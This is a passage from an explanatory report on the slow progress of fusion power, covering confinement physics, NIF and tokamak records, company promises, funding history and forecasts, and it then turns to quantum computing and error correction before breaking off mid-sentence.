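2. Coils around the ring create a strong magnetic field along it. Charged particles spiral along the field and can't easily cross it, and a ring has no ends for them to escape from.
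3. Another coil, in the hole of the ring, drives an electric current through the gas and turns it into plasma. The current also creates a magnetic field of its own, which twists the main field into a spiral. Without the twist, the particles would soon drift into the wall.
4. Radio waves and beams of fast atoms heat the plasma to more than 10 keV.
5. Nuclei fuse, the field traps the helium, and the neutrons escape to the wall.

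Heat still leaks out, mostly through turbulence, which carries hot plasma from the centre to the edge. A larger machine keeps its heat longer because the heat has further to travel. Stronger magnets also help because they can hold a denser plasma at the same temperature.

In inertial confinement, the fuel has to burn in the instant before it flies apart, because nothing holds it in place. The largest machine of this kind, the National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, fires 192 laser beams into a gold-coated cylinder a few millimetres across. The inside of the cylinder gives off X-rays, which strip the surface from a small capsule of fuel hanging in the middle. As the surface flies outwards, it drives the rest of the capsule inwards, much as a rocket's exhaust pushes the rocket. The collapse heats a spot at the centre until it ignites, and the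 burn spreads into the colder, denser fuel around it.

In a shot on 8 August 2021, the centre of the capsule was about 160 billion times as dense as the plasma in the worked example, and the burn lasted 89 trillionths of a second. The triple product was about 1.6 × 10²². This isn't directly comparable with a tokamak's figure, because the centre of a capsule needs a higher triple product to heat the surrounding fuel in an extremely short time.

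### The triple product since 1957

Wurzel and Hsu collected the published results of fusion experiments in their first paper and added newer results in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2025). By then Hsu worked for the investment firm Lowercarbon Capital, but the figures for magnetic machines come from scientific publications that others can check.

| Year | Machine | Triple product (keV·s/m³) | Increase still needed for ignition |
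|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | ZETA, Britain | 9.0 × 10¹⁴ | 3.2 million times |
| 1969 | T-3, Soviet Union | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 145,000 times |
| 1978 | Alcator A, United States | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 120 times |
| 1984 | Alcator C, United States | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 24 times |
| 1991 | JET, Britain | 6.1 × 10²⁰ | 4.8 times |
| 1995 | TFTR, United States | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | 3.7 times |
| 2021 | JET, Britain | 2.2 × 10²⁰ | 13 times |
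| 2023 | JET, Britain | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 21 times |

Between 1957 and 1995 the record rose by a factor of almost 900,000, doubling about every two years. No tokamak in the compilation has beaten the 1995 figure, although the trend would have reached the ignition value before 2000 if it had continued. The table also somewhat understates the gap to ignition, because its values describe the centre of the plasma, which is hotter and denser than the edge.

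The stall is partly due to the choice of measure. TFTR set its record with nuclei at 43 keV, well above the most useful temperature. JET had a lower triple product in 1997, but it produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 26 megawatts of heating, which is still the best ratio for any tokamak. In 2021 and 2023 JET's operators wanted long pulses and practice for a larger machine, rather than to break either record. They released 59 and then 69 megajoules (MJ) in single pulses, more fusion energy than any earlier experiment.

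But progress did stall. Going much further required a tokamak much larger than JET, or one with much stronger magnets that was still big enough to hold its heat, and nobody has finished building either yet.

Laser fusion progressed differently. NIF's record fusion yield was 14 kilojoules in September 2013 and 170 kilojoules in February 2021. The August 2021 shot released 1,300 kilojoules, nearly eight times as much, with about the same laser energy. The jump came when the centre of the capsule became hot enough to ignite the surrounding fuel. Near this threshold, a small improvement in the capsule or the laser can multiply the output, so seven years of fairly slow gains gave little indication of how close the threshold was.

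### From fusion gain to affordable electricity

The fusion gain, written Q, is the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to the fuel. In laser experiments, physicists by convention count all the laser energy that reaches the target, although very little of it gets into the fuel.

On 5 December 2022, NIF's lasers delivered 2.05 MJ of light to the target, and the fuel released 3.15 MJ. The fusion gain was about 1.5, the first above 1 in a controlled experiment. If the efficiency was what Wurzel and Hsu give as typical of the method, just under 1% of the light's energy went into the motion of the collapsing fuel, and the fuel released about 170 times that amount.

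The facility as a whole, however, drew roughly 300 MJ from the electricity grid to fire the lasers, so the fusion energy was only about 1% of the electricity used. Wurzel and Hsu reserve the term "Kitty Hawk moment", after the place where the Wright brothers first flew, for when a facility's fusion energy equals the electricity it draws. The 2022 shot demonstrated fusion gain but did not meet that definition.

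A power plant has to turn heat into electricity, and a steam turbine converts only about 40% of the heat. At that rate, the 3.15 MJ would have yielded 1.26 MJ of electricity. Replacing the 300 MJ drawn from the grid would have taken a shot that released 750 MJ.

NIF's best result so far came on 7 April 2025:

| Measure | December 2022 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Laser light delivered to the target | 2.05 MJ | 2.08 MJ |
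| Fusion energy released | 3.15 MJ | 8.6 MJ |
| Fusion gain (Q) | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| Fusion energy ÷ electricity drawn (300 MJ) | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Electricity from a 40% turbine ÷ electricity drawn | 0.004 | 0.011 |

A Russian news report from late November, *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026), still gives 8.6 MJ as the record and explains a change in the capsule behind it. The shell contains tungsten to shield the fuel from X-rays that would heat it too early. In older capsules the tungsten formed a layer with sharp edges, where the shell tended to become unstable and mix with the fuel. In the new capsules the layer has gradual edges, and two experiments with them produced up to 2.2 times as many neutrons as the closest comparable shot with the old design.

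Ignition has also become easier to repeat. OKDiario's *California fires the world's largest energy laser at a target* reports that ten shots had achieved ignition by October 2025. Qubit's *A Földön valaha látott legfényesebb röntgensugarakat sikerült előállítani egy amerikai fúziós kísérletben* (2026) describes another experiment, in which researchers from Los Alamos cut windows in the cylinder to let X-rays out, and the fuel still ignited and released 2.4 MJ. They want to use the X-rays to test materials for the American nuclear weapons programme, which NIF exists mainly to support.

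NIF's lasers are old and inefficient, and a power plant would use better ones. Wurzel and Hsu give a formula for the net electricity that a plant could sell for each unit it feeds back to its own heating system:

0.4 × e × (Q + 1) − 1,

where e is the efficiency with which the plant turns electricity into heating for the fuel. They expect e to be about 0.1 for lasers. A laser plant would then break even at a Q of 24 and need about 100 to be practical, when it would sell three units for every unit it used. Magnetic machines heat their fuel much more efficiently. With an e of 0.7, a tokamak would break even at a Q below 3, though Wurzel and Hsu think a practical one would need about 20. NIF's Q of 4 is therefore further from a power plant than the same figure would be in a tokamak.

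Fusion electricity also has to be affordable. OKDiario reports that a laser plant would have to fire roughly 5 to 20 times a second, and NIF has taken years to achieve ten ignited shots. A shot that matched the record would produce about one kilowatt-hour of electricity, before subtracting what the lasers used. A household pays well under a dollar for a kilowatt-hour, and that money would have to cover a precisely made capsule, its gold-coated cylinder and a share of the plant's other costs.

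### ITER and SPARC

Two tokamaks under construction should perform much better than JET. ITER, an international project in southern France, is designed to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, which is a Q of 10. It has no turbine, so it will not generate electricity. Under the schedule that ITER announced in 2024, research begins in 2034 and operation with deuterium and tritium in 2039.

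Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), a private company, is building the much smaller SPARC in Devens, Massachusetts. Its magnets use a newer kind of superconductor that can produce a field of 12.2 tesla in the plasma. The pressure that a magnetic field can hold rises with the square of its strength, and fusion power rises with the square of the pressure, so doubling the field can give sixteen times the power from the same volume. The projections that Wurzel and Hsu list for the two machines show what this is worth:

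| | ITER | SPARC |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclei per cubic metre | 1 × 10²⁰ | 4 × 10²⁰ |
| Temperature | 20 keV | 20 keV |
| Confinement time | 3.7 seconds | 0.77 seconds |
| Triple product (keV·s/m³) | 7.4 × 10²¹ | 6.2 × 10²¹ |

SPARC would lose heat almost five times as fast as ITER, but its plasma would be four times as dense, which nearly makes up for the faster loss. Both figures are above the ignition value, yet neither project expects ignition, because the figures are again for the centre of the plasma and impurities in a real plasma increase the losses.

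The reports on SPARC's progress come from CFS itself. At a Las Vegas trade show in January 2026, the company's marketing chief, Joe Paluska, told Los Angeles Times' *The 'Power Move'* (2026), part of a promotional section, that the machine was about 70% complete and would start in 2027. He added that fusion was two years away, not thirty. He was promising a demonstration, since SPARC, like ITER, will not generate electricity. In July the chief executive put completion at about 80% and gave no new date, according to POWER's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*. A month later Shankland (2026) wrote on the company's blog, in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, that SPARC would start operating "in coming months". It will first make a plasma at low power and attempt a Q above 1 later.

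Shankland reports that CFS designed SPARC for a Q above 10, so it could fall well short of that and still exceed 1. He also says the company has tested thirteen of the main magnets, which perform almost identically. CFS's chief scientist says the magnets were the part that outside experts had doubted.

The more modest goal has independent support. JET, a tokamak of the same general kind as SPARC, reached a Q of 0.63 with weaker magnets. A plasma with a Q of 10 would be much less familiar. Helium nuclei carry a fifth of the fusion energy, so at that level they would heat the plasma twice as strongly as the external heaters do. In JET's best shot, they added only about an eighth as much heat as the external heaters. No tokamak has yet held a plasma that mostly heats itself, and physicists can't be sure that such a plasma will lose heat as their models predict.

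### Companies trying other methods

General Fusion, a Canadian company, forms a magnetised plasma and squeezes it with a metal wall in a few thousandths of a second. This is much slower than a laser implosion and needs neither lasers nor superconducting magnets. But the plasma has to keep its heat while the wall closes in, which is difficult. In a 2018 experiment that used explosives to drive the wall, the compression took 139 millionths of a second, but the electrons lost their heat in about 50. Wurzel and Hsu record that the nuclei warmed only from 0.60 to 0.63 keV.

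The company's newer machine has done better. In August 2026 General Fusion (2026) reported that it had heated a plasma to about 0.72 keV. On 8 October General Fusion (2026) announced that the electrons had reached 1.1 keV just before the strongest compression. The UK Atomic Energy Authority helped make the measurement and co-wrote the paper, so the result carries more weight than an ordinary company announcement, although the paper had not yet passed peer review. American News Group's *The Unconventional Route to Fusion Power Just Hit a World First*, a promotional article, adds that a second instrument read about 1.2 keV and that the temperature of the nuclei at most doubled.

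If the result holds up, the compression now heats the plasma faster than it cools. But 1.1 keV is a little below the temperature at the centre of the Sun and about a quarter of the 4.3 keV minimum for ignition, and a reactor would need about 14 keV. It is also the temperature of the electrons, whereas fusion depends on the temperature of the nuclei. General Fusion's next goal is 10 keV. If no heat escaped and the plasma started in the same state, reaching that temperature would require squeezing it to about one twenty-seventh of its volume at 1.1 keV. After that the company hopes to meet Lawson's condition and open a first plant around 2035.

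Pacific Fusion, an American company, plans to crush small containers of fuel with pulses of electric current, much as MagLIF does. Its stated target for 2030 is a shot that releases more fusion energy than the machine stored beforehand. That is much more ambitious than a Q above 1, because it counts the energy the machine loses on the way to the fuel. In July the company announced that a prototype of its pulsed-power equipment at Livermore had reached a milestone (POWER, 2026). In August it began building its research site in Albuquerque and signed a cooperation agreement with the US nuclear weapons agency, as NNSA (2026) confirmed. The agreement is not an assessment of whether the design will work. MagLIF is the closest published experiment, and its fuel would have to be several times hotter.

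Another company's record shows roughly how far private machines are from NIF. *Fuse Touts 'Highest' Neutron Yield by Any Fusion Company* (Proctor, 2026) reports Fuse Energy Technologies' claim to have produced 1.27 × 10¹² neutrons in one shot, more than any other commercial fusion company. The reactions that produce that many neutrons release at most a few joules. NIF's record shot produced about 3 × 10¹⁸ neutrons, more than two million times as many.

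## Fusion power: why the predicted power plants did not arrive

According to an old joke, fusion power is thirty years away and always will be. Physicists were already telling a version of it in the 1970s. *Will We Ever Get Fusion Power?* (2024), a history from the Washington think tank IFP, records that they called fusion a very reliable science because a reactor "was always just 20 years away".

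### Forty years of forecasts

Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) tested the joke in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* They searched the literature for phrases such as "years away" and collected 45 publications from between 1985 and 2022. They recorded how many years away each publication put fusion power, using the middle of any range. They then separated forecasts of the first plant to feed a grid from forecasts of the first commercial plant, and fitted a curve to each group. The table gives their results for the first plant on the grid and the date each result implies.

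| Year | Expected wait for fusion power on the grid | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 19.3 years | 2012 |
| 2003 | 28.3 years | 2031 |
| 2013 | 27.8 years | 2041 |
| 2023 | 17.8 years | 2041 |

The joke that fusion power is always the same number of years away is not strictly true, because the predicted wait has changed. If the forecasts had been accurate, the wait would have fallen by ten years every decade. Instead, it rose by nine years between 1993 and 2003 and hardly changed over the next decade, so the implied date slipped from 2012 to 2041. Between 2013 and 2023 the wait fell by ten years and the implied date stayed at 2041, which is the most encouraging result in the review.

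The evidence is weaker than such precise figures make it seem. When Takeda and his colleagues fitted straight lines instead of curves, neither group showed a statistically significant trend. The curves fit better but still explain less than half of the variation. About a dozen of the entries merely quote the joke, but the reviewers counted them as forecasts because they assumed that anyone who repeated a number agreed with it. They recorded a 2011 book as a forecast of 50 years, although it set out to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away. Several of the most recent entries report what private companies hope to do, so part of the fall may come from a change in who was making the forecasts.

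Even a perfect survey would show only what people expected, not that the new expectations are better than those of 1993, which pointed to 2012. Shutaro Takeda also has an interest in the hopeful reading, since he co-founded the company Kyoto Fusioneering and is its chief strategist. In 2026 he told Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?* that scientists now believe fusion is 17.8 years away. That was his figure for 2023, and it should have dropped below 15 by 2026.

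### Promises with dates

Promises about particular machines are easier to judge. Lyman Spitzer, who began the American fusion programme at Princeton in 1951, expected to know within four years whether controlled fusion was possible. If it was, he planned to have essentially a prototype reactor running within ten. In 1980 Congress passed a law calling for a demonstration reactor by 2000, but never provided the money. ITER's designers planned in 1997 to finish it in 2008. After a redesign they promised it for 2016, and research there is now due to begin in 2034.

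Helion Energy, a company in Everett, Washington, builds machines that fire two rings of plasma at each other and squeeze them with magnets. As the plasma expands, it pushes back on the magnetic field, and Helion wants to draw electricity directly from that push, without a steam turbine. In late 2021 the company announced that it would demonstrate net electricity, meaning more than the machine consumes, in 2024. Becker (2025) reports in *Nuclear fusion is the tech that could power AI* that 2024 passed without news of such a demonstration.

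Polaris, the prototype that was supposed to do this, only started operating late that year. POWER's *Helion Announces Fusion Milestone, Moves Closer to Commercial Deployment* reports Helion's claim that it reached 150 million degrees Celsius in January 2026. Helion says a commercial machine needs 250 to 300 million. *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) found that the company had also changed its goal for Polaris from "net electricity" to "demonstrating electricity from fusion". The new goal is much easier because a machine could meet it while consuming far more electricity than it produced.

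In 2023 Helion also signed a contract to supply Microsoft with electricity. TRT World's *Microsoft signs energy deal with nuclear fusion company Helion* reported at the time that the plant would be online by 2028, with a target of at least 50 megawatts after a year of ramping up. Helion has since removed from its website a prediction that the plant would begin producing electricity by 2028. It now promises "initial operations" that year, without defining the term. Helion's public affairs director, Jackie Siebens, told a conference that the plant would "in no universe" reach 50 megawatts in 2028.

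That admission is consistent with the original announcement, which allowed a year for ramping up. But it is no longer clear that Helion will deliver any electricity in 2028. Siebens said the contract requires Helion to connect to the grid and start operations by the end of that year, and Neuhauser could not determine whether this includes supplying power. The Spokesman-Review's *Microsoft AI demands more power. Can a WA fusion company supply it?* reports that Helion must pay Microsoft penalties if it fails, and that it had not yet built the plant's building.

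Physicists have raised more basic doubts. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris probably wouldn't release enough fusion energy to make up for its losses. Helion's design requires the nuclei to stay much hotter than the electrons, and Karl Lackner found that they probably wouldn't in a power plant. Helion replies that it can recover electrical energy far more efficiently than older estimates assume, and before the nuclei cool. Outsiders can't easily check these claims because the company publishes few details.

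The missed date did not deter investors. *Helion funding round grows to $500M amid uncertainty* (Stiffler, 2026) reported in September that Helion had added another $35 million to a funding round it had announced in June. According to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026), companies without a clear route to revenue struggle to raise money. Founders therefore have a reason to announce early dates, which is a reason to trust those dates less.

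### Too little money

Physicists agree that fusion is possible, and many fusion researchers blame the delay in building power plants on a lack of money. Their favourite evidence is a plan from 1976.

That year, American researchers set out several programmes with different budgets. The money would pay for the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR), which was already under construction at Princeton, then a tokamak large enough to ignite, an experimental power reactor and finally a demonstration plant. The planners projected that the fastest programme would produce the demonstration plant in 1990 and the slowest in 2005. They also described an option, now called "fusion never", in which the budget stayed at its current level and research continued with no specific plan to build the later machines.

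| Year | US government fusion budget |
|---|---|
| 1953 | $1.1 million |
| 1958 | nearly $30 million |
| 1967 | just under $24 million |
| 1977 | $316 million |
| 1984 | $468.5 million |
| 2026 | $806 million |

The 2026 figure comes from CSIS's *Powering U.S. Innovation* and the others from IFP. None is adjusted for inflation. Consumer prices have roughly tripled since 1984, so the 2026 budget has little more than half the purchasing power of the 1984 budget. After the 1984 peak, spending fell below the "fusion never" level and stayed there.

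Fusion budgets roughly followed the price of oil. They rose after the 1973 oil embargo and fell after oil lost almost 70% of its real price between 1981 and 1986. In 1986 the government cancelled a large magnetic machine at Livermore without running any experiments on it. It then cancelled three successive designs for a tokamak to follow TFTR, and closed TFTR itself after the 1996 budget cuts. Paz-Soldan, who directs Columbia University's fusion centre, calls this level of funding "sub-critical" in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*. He argues that the programme stagnated for twenty years because its funding did not cover all the problems it had to solve.

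The 1976 plan shows that the planners did not expect a power plant on the budget they later got, but not that a larger budget would have produced one. They were asking for the money themselves, and they made their projections before anyone had operated a tokamak as large as TFTR. The government did pay for TFTR, whose designers wanted it to release more fusion energy than it took to heat the plasma, but it never released more than about a third as much. Europe and Japan built machines for similar purposes, and neither broke even in the 1980s. Robert Hirsch, who had pushed the American programme towards large tokamaks, said in 1985 that the tokamak was probably an impractical design for a reactor.

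Generous funding did eventually produce a result in laser fusion. The American budget for it nearly tripled between 1995 and 1999, to $508 million, because weapons designers needed a substitute for nuclear tests. NIF opened seven years late, at nearly twice its planned cost, and took another thirteen years to release more fusion energy than its lasers delivered. More money for tokamaks would probably have brought a successor to TFTR much sooner and shortened the stall in tokamak performance after 1995. It is unclear whether a demonstration plant would have followed by 2005.

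Private investors are now testing the explanation that fusion lacked money. *Bringing Fusion Energy to the Grid*, a policy digest from the University of Pennsylvania's Kleinman Center, puts total private funding at $420 million by 2015, $1.5 billion by 2020 and $9.8 billion by 2025. Investors therefore put in about $1.1 billion between 2016 and 2020 and $8.3 billion in the next five years. The latest annual figure, $4.48 billion, comes from an industry survey of 56 companies reported in Cyprus Mail's *Global fusion energy investments hit record $4.48 billion* (2026). But companies that answered an earlier survey estimated that they would need over $77 billion more to reach the market, several times what the industry has raised so far.

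### Hard physics and few attempts

Fusion's pioneers had some reason for optimism. Fermi's team had built a working reactor four years after the discovery of fission, and weapons designers had developed the hydrogen bomb in less than three years. Spitzer calculated how a plasma would behave by assuming that its particles moved independently, which would let them flow smoothly along the magnetic field. In his first machine, the plasma reached only about half the expected temperature and escaped much faster than he had predicted. The particles were acting together, which made the plasma churn and wriggle out of the field.

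British physicists announced in 1957 that they had achieved fusion in a machine called ZETA, but withdrew the claim a few months later. They had overestimated the temperature because a few particles were unusually fast. Researchers kept finding new kinds of plasma instability through the 1960s. The physicist Harold Furth recalled that machines that looked wonderful in calculations "didn't work worth a damn" when people turned them on.

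Spitzer had assumed that work on fusion would end if plasmas proved hard to confine. Researchers kept going, and in this case their persistence led to progress after seventeen years. The Soviet tokamak rescued the field in 1968, although nobody really knew why it performed so well.

Fusion's triple product improved about as fast as computer chips did, as supporters sometimes point out, but IFP considers the comparison misleading because chips already worked. Inventions that barely work often improve much faster. Guglielmo Marconi increased the range of radio from about 30 feet in 1894 to about 2,100 miles in 1901, a factor of 370,000. The first fission reactor produced half a watt in 1942, and submarine reactors produced ten million watts in 1954. After more than seventy years of research, no magnetic fusion machine has ignited a plasma.

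A plasma that ignites would not be enough for a power plant either. Fusion of deuterium and tritium gives off about three times as many fast neutrons as a fission reactor of the same power, and each carries about ten times as much energy. These neutrons weaken metals and make them radioactive. Weston Stacey, a fusion engineer at Georgia Tech, answered some of these worries in *Commentaries on Criticisms of Magnetic Fusion* (1999). He accepted that a stainless steel inner wall would need replacing about once a year, but added that parts more than half a metre from the plasma would last as long as the plant, and that better alloys were on the way. Researchers still cannot test those alloys properly because, according to Becker, no facility can expose them to fusion neutrons for years at a time.

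Fuel is another problem. A plant with 1,000 megawatts of fusion power would burn about 56 kilograms of tritium in a year of continuous operation. The thirty or so fission reactors that make tritium today together produce less than four kilograms a year. A fusion plant would therefore have to breed its own tritium in a blanket containing lithium, and nobody has built a full-scale one. Each fusion reaction uses up one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, which can make at most one replacement in the most common lithium breeding process. Some neutrons escape or hit something else, so the blanket would also need a material such as beryllium or lead that releases extra neutrons when struck.

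The size of the machines makes all these problems slower to solve. The Wright brothers could make dozens of glides in a day, but ITER, which governments began planning in the 1980s, is still under construction. Alberto Loarte, who heads ITER's science division, told Becker that a fusion experiment needs 10 to 15 years after it is built to approach its best performance. Commercial plants could also be slow to improve. Griffiths, Pearson and colleagues point out in *The commercialisation of fusion for the energy market* that if a reactor takes ten years to build, investors must order the next one before they can learn from the first.

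High-temperature superconducting magnets, which SPARC uses, are the best answer to this problem because they allow a tokamak small enough to build in years rather than decades. But a small machine has less room between the hot plasma and the cold magnets, and SPARC will be able to run for only about 30 seconds at a time. Loarte warns that SPARC might produce plenty of fusion power in a way that doesn't carry over to a reactor. Helion has gone further towards rapid trials. It has built seven prototypes and learned quickly from them, but it has not yet produced net electricity.

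The physicist John Holdren, who was President Obama's science adviser and began working on fusion in the 1960s, thinks companies badly underestimate how much work remains. In the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024), he argues that the problems beyond breaking even are not much easier than breaking even. He calculates that the 2023 record shot at JET could have yielded about 7 megawatts of electricity while the facility drew about 500. The gap would be smaller in newer designs, because JET's copper magnets used a great deal of power that superconducting magnets would save. His figures for laser fusion are harder to rebut. The targets cost around $10,000 each when he last checked, and he thinks a power plant would need them for a few cents.

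Holdren would bet against a successful commercial reactor before 2050. He says he has not followed the field closely since 2017, and he does not discuss the new magnets. But neutron damage and tritium would be as much of a problem for a small tokamak as for a large one. Fusion companies also name neutron-resistant materials and tritium supply among their main long-term challenges, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says*.

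### Whether anyone would buy a fusion plant

Lawrence Lidsky, a nuclear engineer at MIT who had worked on fusion for about twenty years, predicted in *The Trouble with Fusion* (1983) that if researchers produced a reactor, "no one will want it". He reasoned that fast neutrons would damage the structure and make it radioactive, so any deuterium-tritium reactor would be large, complex, expensive and unreliable. Electricity companies could already buy fission reactors, so a fusion reactor would have to be significantly better.

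Lidsky wanted researchers to pursue fuels that release no neutrons, though he admitted that nobody knew how to build a reactor for them. Stacey replied that such fuels react so slowly that a reactor would need much higher pressure or a much larger plasma. He also disputed Lidsky's estimates of size, and noted that engineers had made other complex machines, such as jet airliners, reliable. But he conceded that he expected fusion electricity in the middle of this century to cost about 25% more than electricity from coal, 50% more than from advanced fission reactors and twice as much as from natural gas. He thought that further research, carbon taxes or cheaper waste disposal might narrow the gap.

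*Renewable Energy Groups Covet* records that in 1994, American renewable-energy groups complained that fusion received more federal research money than solar, wind and bioenergy combined. Solar power has since become a much stronger competitor to fusion. Large solar farms now produce electricity for 3 to 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, and gas plants for slightly more. The Kleinman Center says electricity from the first fusion plants may cost more than 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

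A fusion plant could run at night and in winter, so its electricity might be worth more than solar power. Cheaper batteries reduce that advantage, at least for the hours after sunset. Fusion's market share could also depend heavily on construction costs. Griffiths and colleagues describe a model in which fusion has 43% of the electricity market by 2100 if plants cost 30% less to build than expected, and none of it if they cost 30% more.

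Supporters now reply that data centres have changed the market. Companies that run AI need enormous amounts of electricity, want it around the clock and may pay extra for a clean supply. Microsoft's campus near the Helion site could use as much power as a medium-sized city. But Microsoft's contract is weak evidence that it needs fusion, because the company says it is bringing all of its own power to the area even if fusion fails. Data centres also need electricity now, and their owners may have bought it elsewhere by the time fusion is ready.

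Some economists doubt that the fusion industry will ever sell electricity. In *Nuclear fusion research shifts focus*, Dering, Wimmers and colleagues (2026) call the use of fusion for energy "not feasible" and report that companies are specialising in niche products instead.

Weak demand held fusion back by reducing research budgets rather than through electricity companies' purchasing decisions, since no company has ever had a working fusion reactor to buy. Governments paid for large machines when oil was expensive and cancelled their successors when it became cheap. The difficulty of the physics made this worse, because each step took longer than politicians' interest lasted.

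### What fusion has achieved

Fusion has arrived only as a demonstration, in the shots at NIF that ignited. Nobody has demonstrated a machine that produces more electricity than it consumes, so fusion power is neither practical nor widely used. In 2025 the plasma physicist Daniel Jassby told Becker that no fusion experiment had produced even a tiny amount of electric power.

Official and commercial forecasts put the first plants in the next decade. The US Department of Energy wants fusion power on the grid by the mid-2030s, according to Orrick's *U.S. DOE Finalizes Roadmap to Accelerate Commercial Fusion* (2026), and 71% of the companies in the industry survey expect a plant to supply power by the 2030s. Steven Cowley, director of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, is confident that a pilot plant could produce net electricity by the late 2030s. But he expects such plants to need about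 ten years of testing, and he told the Financial Times that a commercial reactor is more likely around mid-century, according to TechSpot.

It is less clear whether fusion refutes the claim that a sound design and fifty years of serious funding will always produce a practical machine. Governments have paid for fusion research for 75 years, but Spitzer's original design was not sound, and supporters would say the funding was seldom serious. A defender of the claim could count the fifty years from 1997, when ITER's engineers completed a detailed design that five review boards later judged workable. They would then end in 2047, close to Cowley's date for a commercial reactor. But ITER is an experiment, not a power plant, and a defender who chooses the starting date in hindsight can always choose one less than fifty years ago.

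## Quantum computing: error correction, its doubters and the forecasts

Fusion is known to be possible because it powers the Sun and the hydrogen bomb, but quantum computers had no such precedent. As interest in them grew in the 1990s, some physicists and mathematicians argued that a large one could never work, however much money and time engineers spent on it. Experiments have since tested part of that argument, although nobody has built a large quantum computer yet.

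### What a quantum computer does

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can also be in a superposition, a weighted combination of 0 and 1. Describing n qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers called amplitudes, one for every possible string of n zeros and ones. Three qubits need 8 amplitudes, and 300 qubits need about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

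Measuring the qubits reveals only one string, chosen at random, so it is misleading to say, as popular accounts often do, that the machine tries every answer at once. The probability of each string is the square of its amplitude's size. But amplitudes can be negative as well as positive, so they can cancel. A good quantum algorithm is a sequence of operations, called gates, that makes the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers add up. Researchers know how to do this for only a few kinds of problem.

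In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, found a way to do it for factoring. This mattered because RSA, an encryption system that protects much of the internet's traffic, relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its two prime factors. A typical key, RSA-2048, uses a number of 617 digits. Shor's method works as follows for the number 15:

1. Choose a smaller number that shares no factor with 15, such as 7.
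2. Divide the powers of 7 by 15 and note the remainders. They are 7, 4, 13, 1, and then 7, 4, 13, 1 again, so they repeat every four steps.
3. Take half of that period, which is 2, and raise 7 to that power. The result is 49, which leaves a remainder of 4.
4. Subtract 1 from this remainder and add 1 to it. The results, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15.

For larger numbers, the last step gives two numbers that usually share a factor with the original, and an ordinary computer can find that factor quickly. Only the second step needs a quantum computer. For a 617-digit number, the period can have hundreds of digits, so nobody could list the remainders one by one. Shor's algorithm calculates them in superposition and uses cancellation to find the period.

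### Errors and the threshold theorem

Qubits easily lose their information when heat, vibration or other disturbances affect them, as Live Science's *A new record in quantum error correction* explains. SciTechDaily's *Physicists Perform “Quantum Surgery” To Fix Errors While Computing* (2026) describes two common errors. In a bit flip, a 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse. In a phase flip, the sign between the two parts of a superposition changes, which spoils the cancellation that the algorithm depends on.

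Good machines now make roughly one error in every thousand operations on a pair of qubits. At that rate, the chance that a thousand operations all succeed is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For ten thousand operations, it is about 1 in 22,000. Breaking RSA-2048 would take billions of operations.

Ordinary computers can protect a bit by copying it. If each of three copies has a 1% chance of flipping, a majority vote is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. Quantum engineers can't copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring a qubit can destroy the information in it. Shor and the physicist Andrew Steane independently found a way around both problems in 1995 and 1996. They spread the information of one logical qubit over several physical qubits, so that no single physical qubit holds it.

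Extra qubits then act as checks. Each one interacts with a small group of data qubits, and measuring it reveals whether the group still fits the expected pattern, but not what the logical qubit contains. A program called a decoder uses the results to work out which errors probably occurred. The checks also deal with small inaccuracies. If a control pulse rotates a qubit two degrees too far, the next check restores the qubit's correct state about 99.97% of the time. Otherwise it leaves a complete flip, which the decoder can find.

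Many experimenters were unconvinced. Serge Haroche, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on single quantum systems, and Jean-Michel Raimond warned in 1996 that the computer scientist's dream was the experimenter's nightmare. Error correction adds qubits and operations, any of which can also fail.

In the late 1990s several groups proved that it could work anyway. According to their threshold theorem, if each component fails with less than a certain probability, a larger code removes errors faster than its extra parts add them. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, give the usual formula:

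logical error rate ∝ (p/pₜ)^((d + 1)/2),

where p is the physical error rate, pₜ is the threshold and d is the code distance, a measure of the code's size. A code of distance 3 can correct any single error, distance 5 any two and distance 7 any three.

Increasing the distance by two multiplies the logical error rate by p/pₜ. If the threshold is 1% and the physical error rate is 0.1%, each step divides the logical error rate by 10, so six steps divide it by a million. If the physical error rate is 2%, each step doubles the logical error rate. The number of qubits grows only as the square of the distance, so a machine with a physical error rate well below the threshold becomes much more reliable with a fairly modest number of extra qubits.

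The proofs assume that errors are mostly independent, or at least that correlations between them weaken quickly with distance and time. They also assume that adding components doesn't make each one less reliable. Mathematics can't guarantee that a real machine meets these assumptions, and the best-known doubters thought it would not.

### Kalai's and Dyakonov's predictions

Gil Kalai, a mathematician at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, accepts quantum mechanics but thinks that noise will always prevent large quantum computers. He gives two main reasons in *The Quantum Computer Puzzle* (2016) and related papers. He expects errors in interacting qubits to be correlated, so that many qubits fail together and overwhelm the error-correcting code. He also argues that if the noise in each operation stays at a fixed level, a machine without error correction can reliably produce only results simple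 enough for an ordinary computer to approximate.

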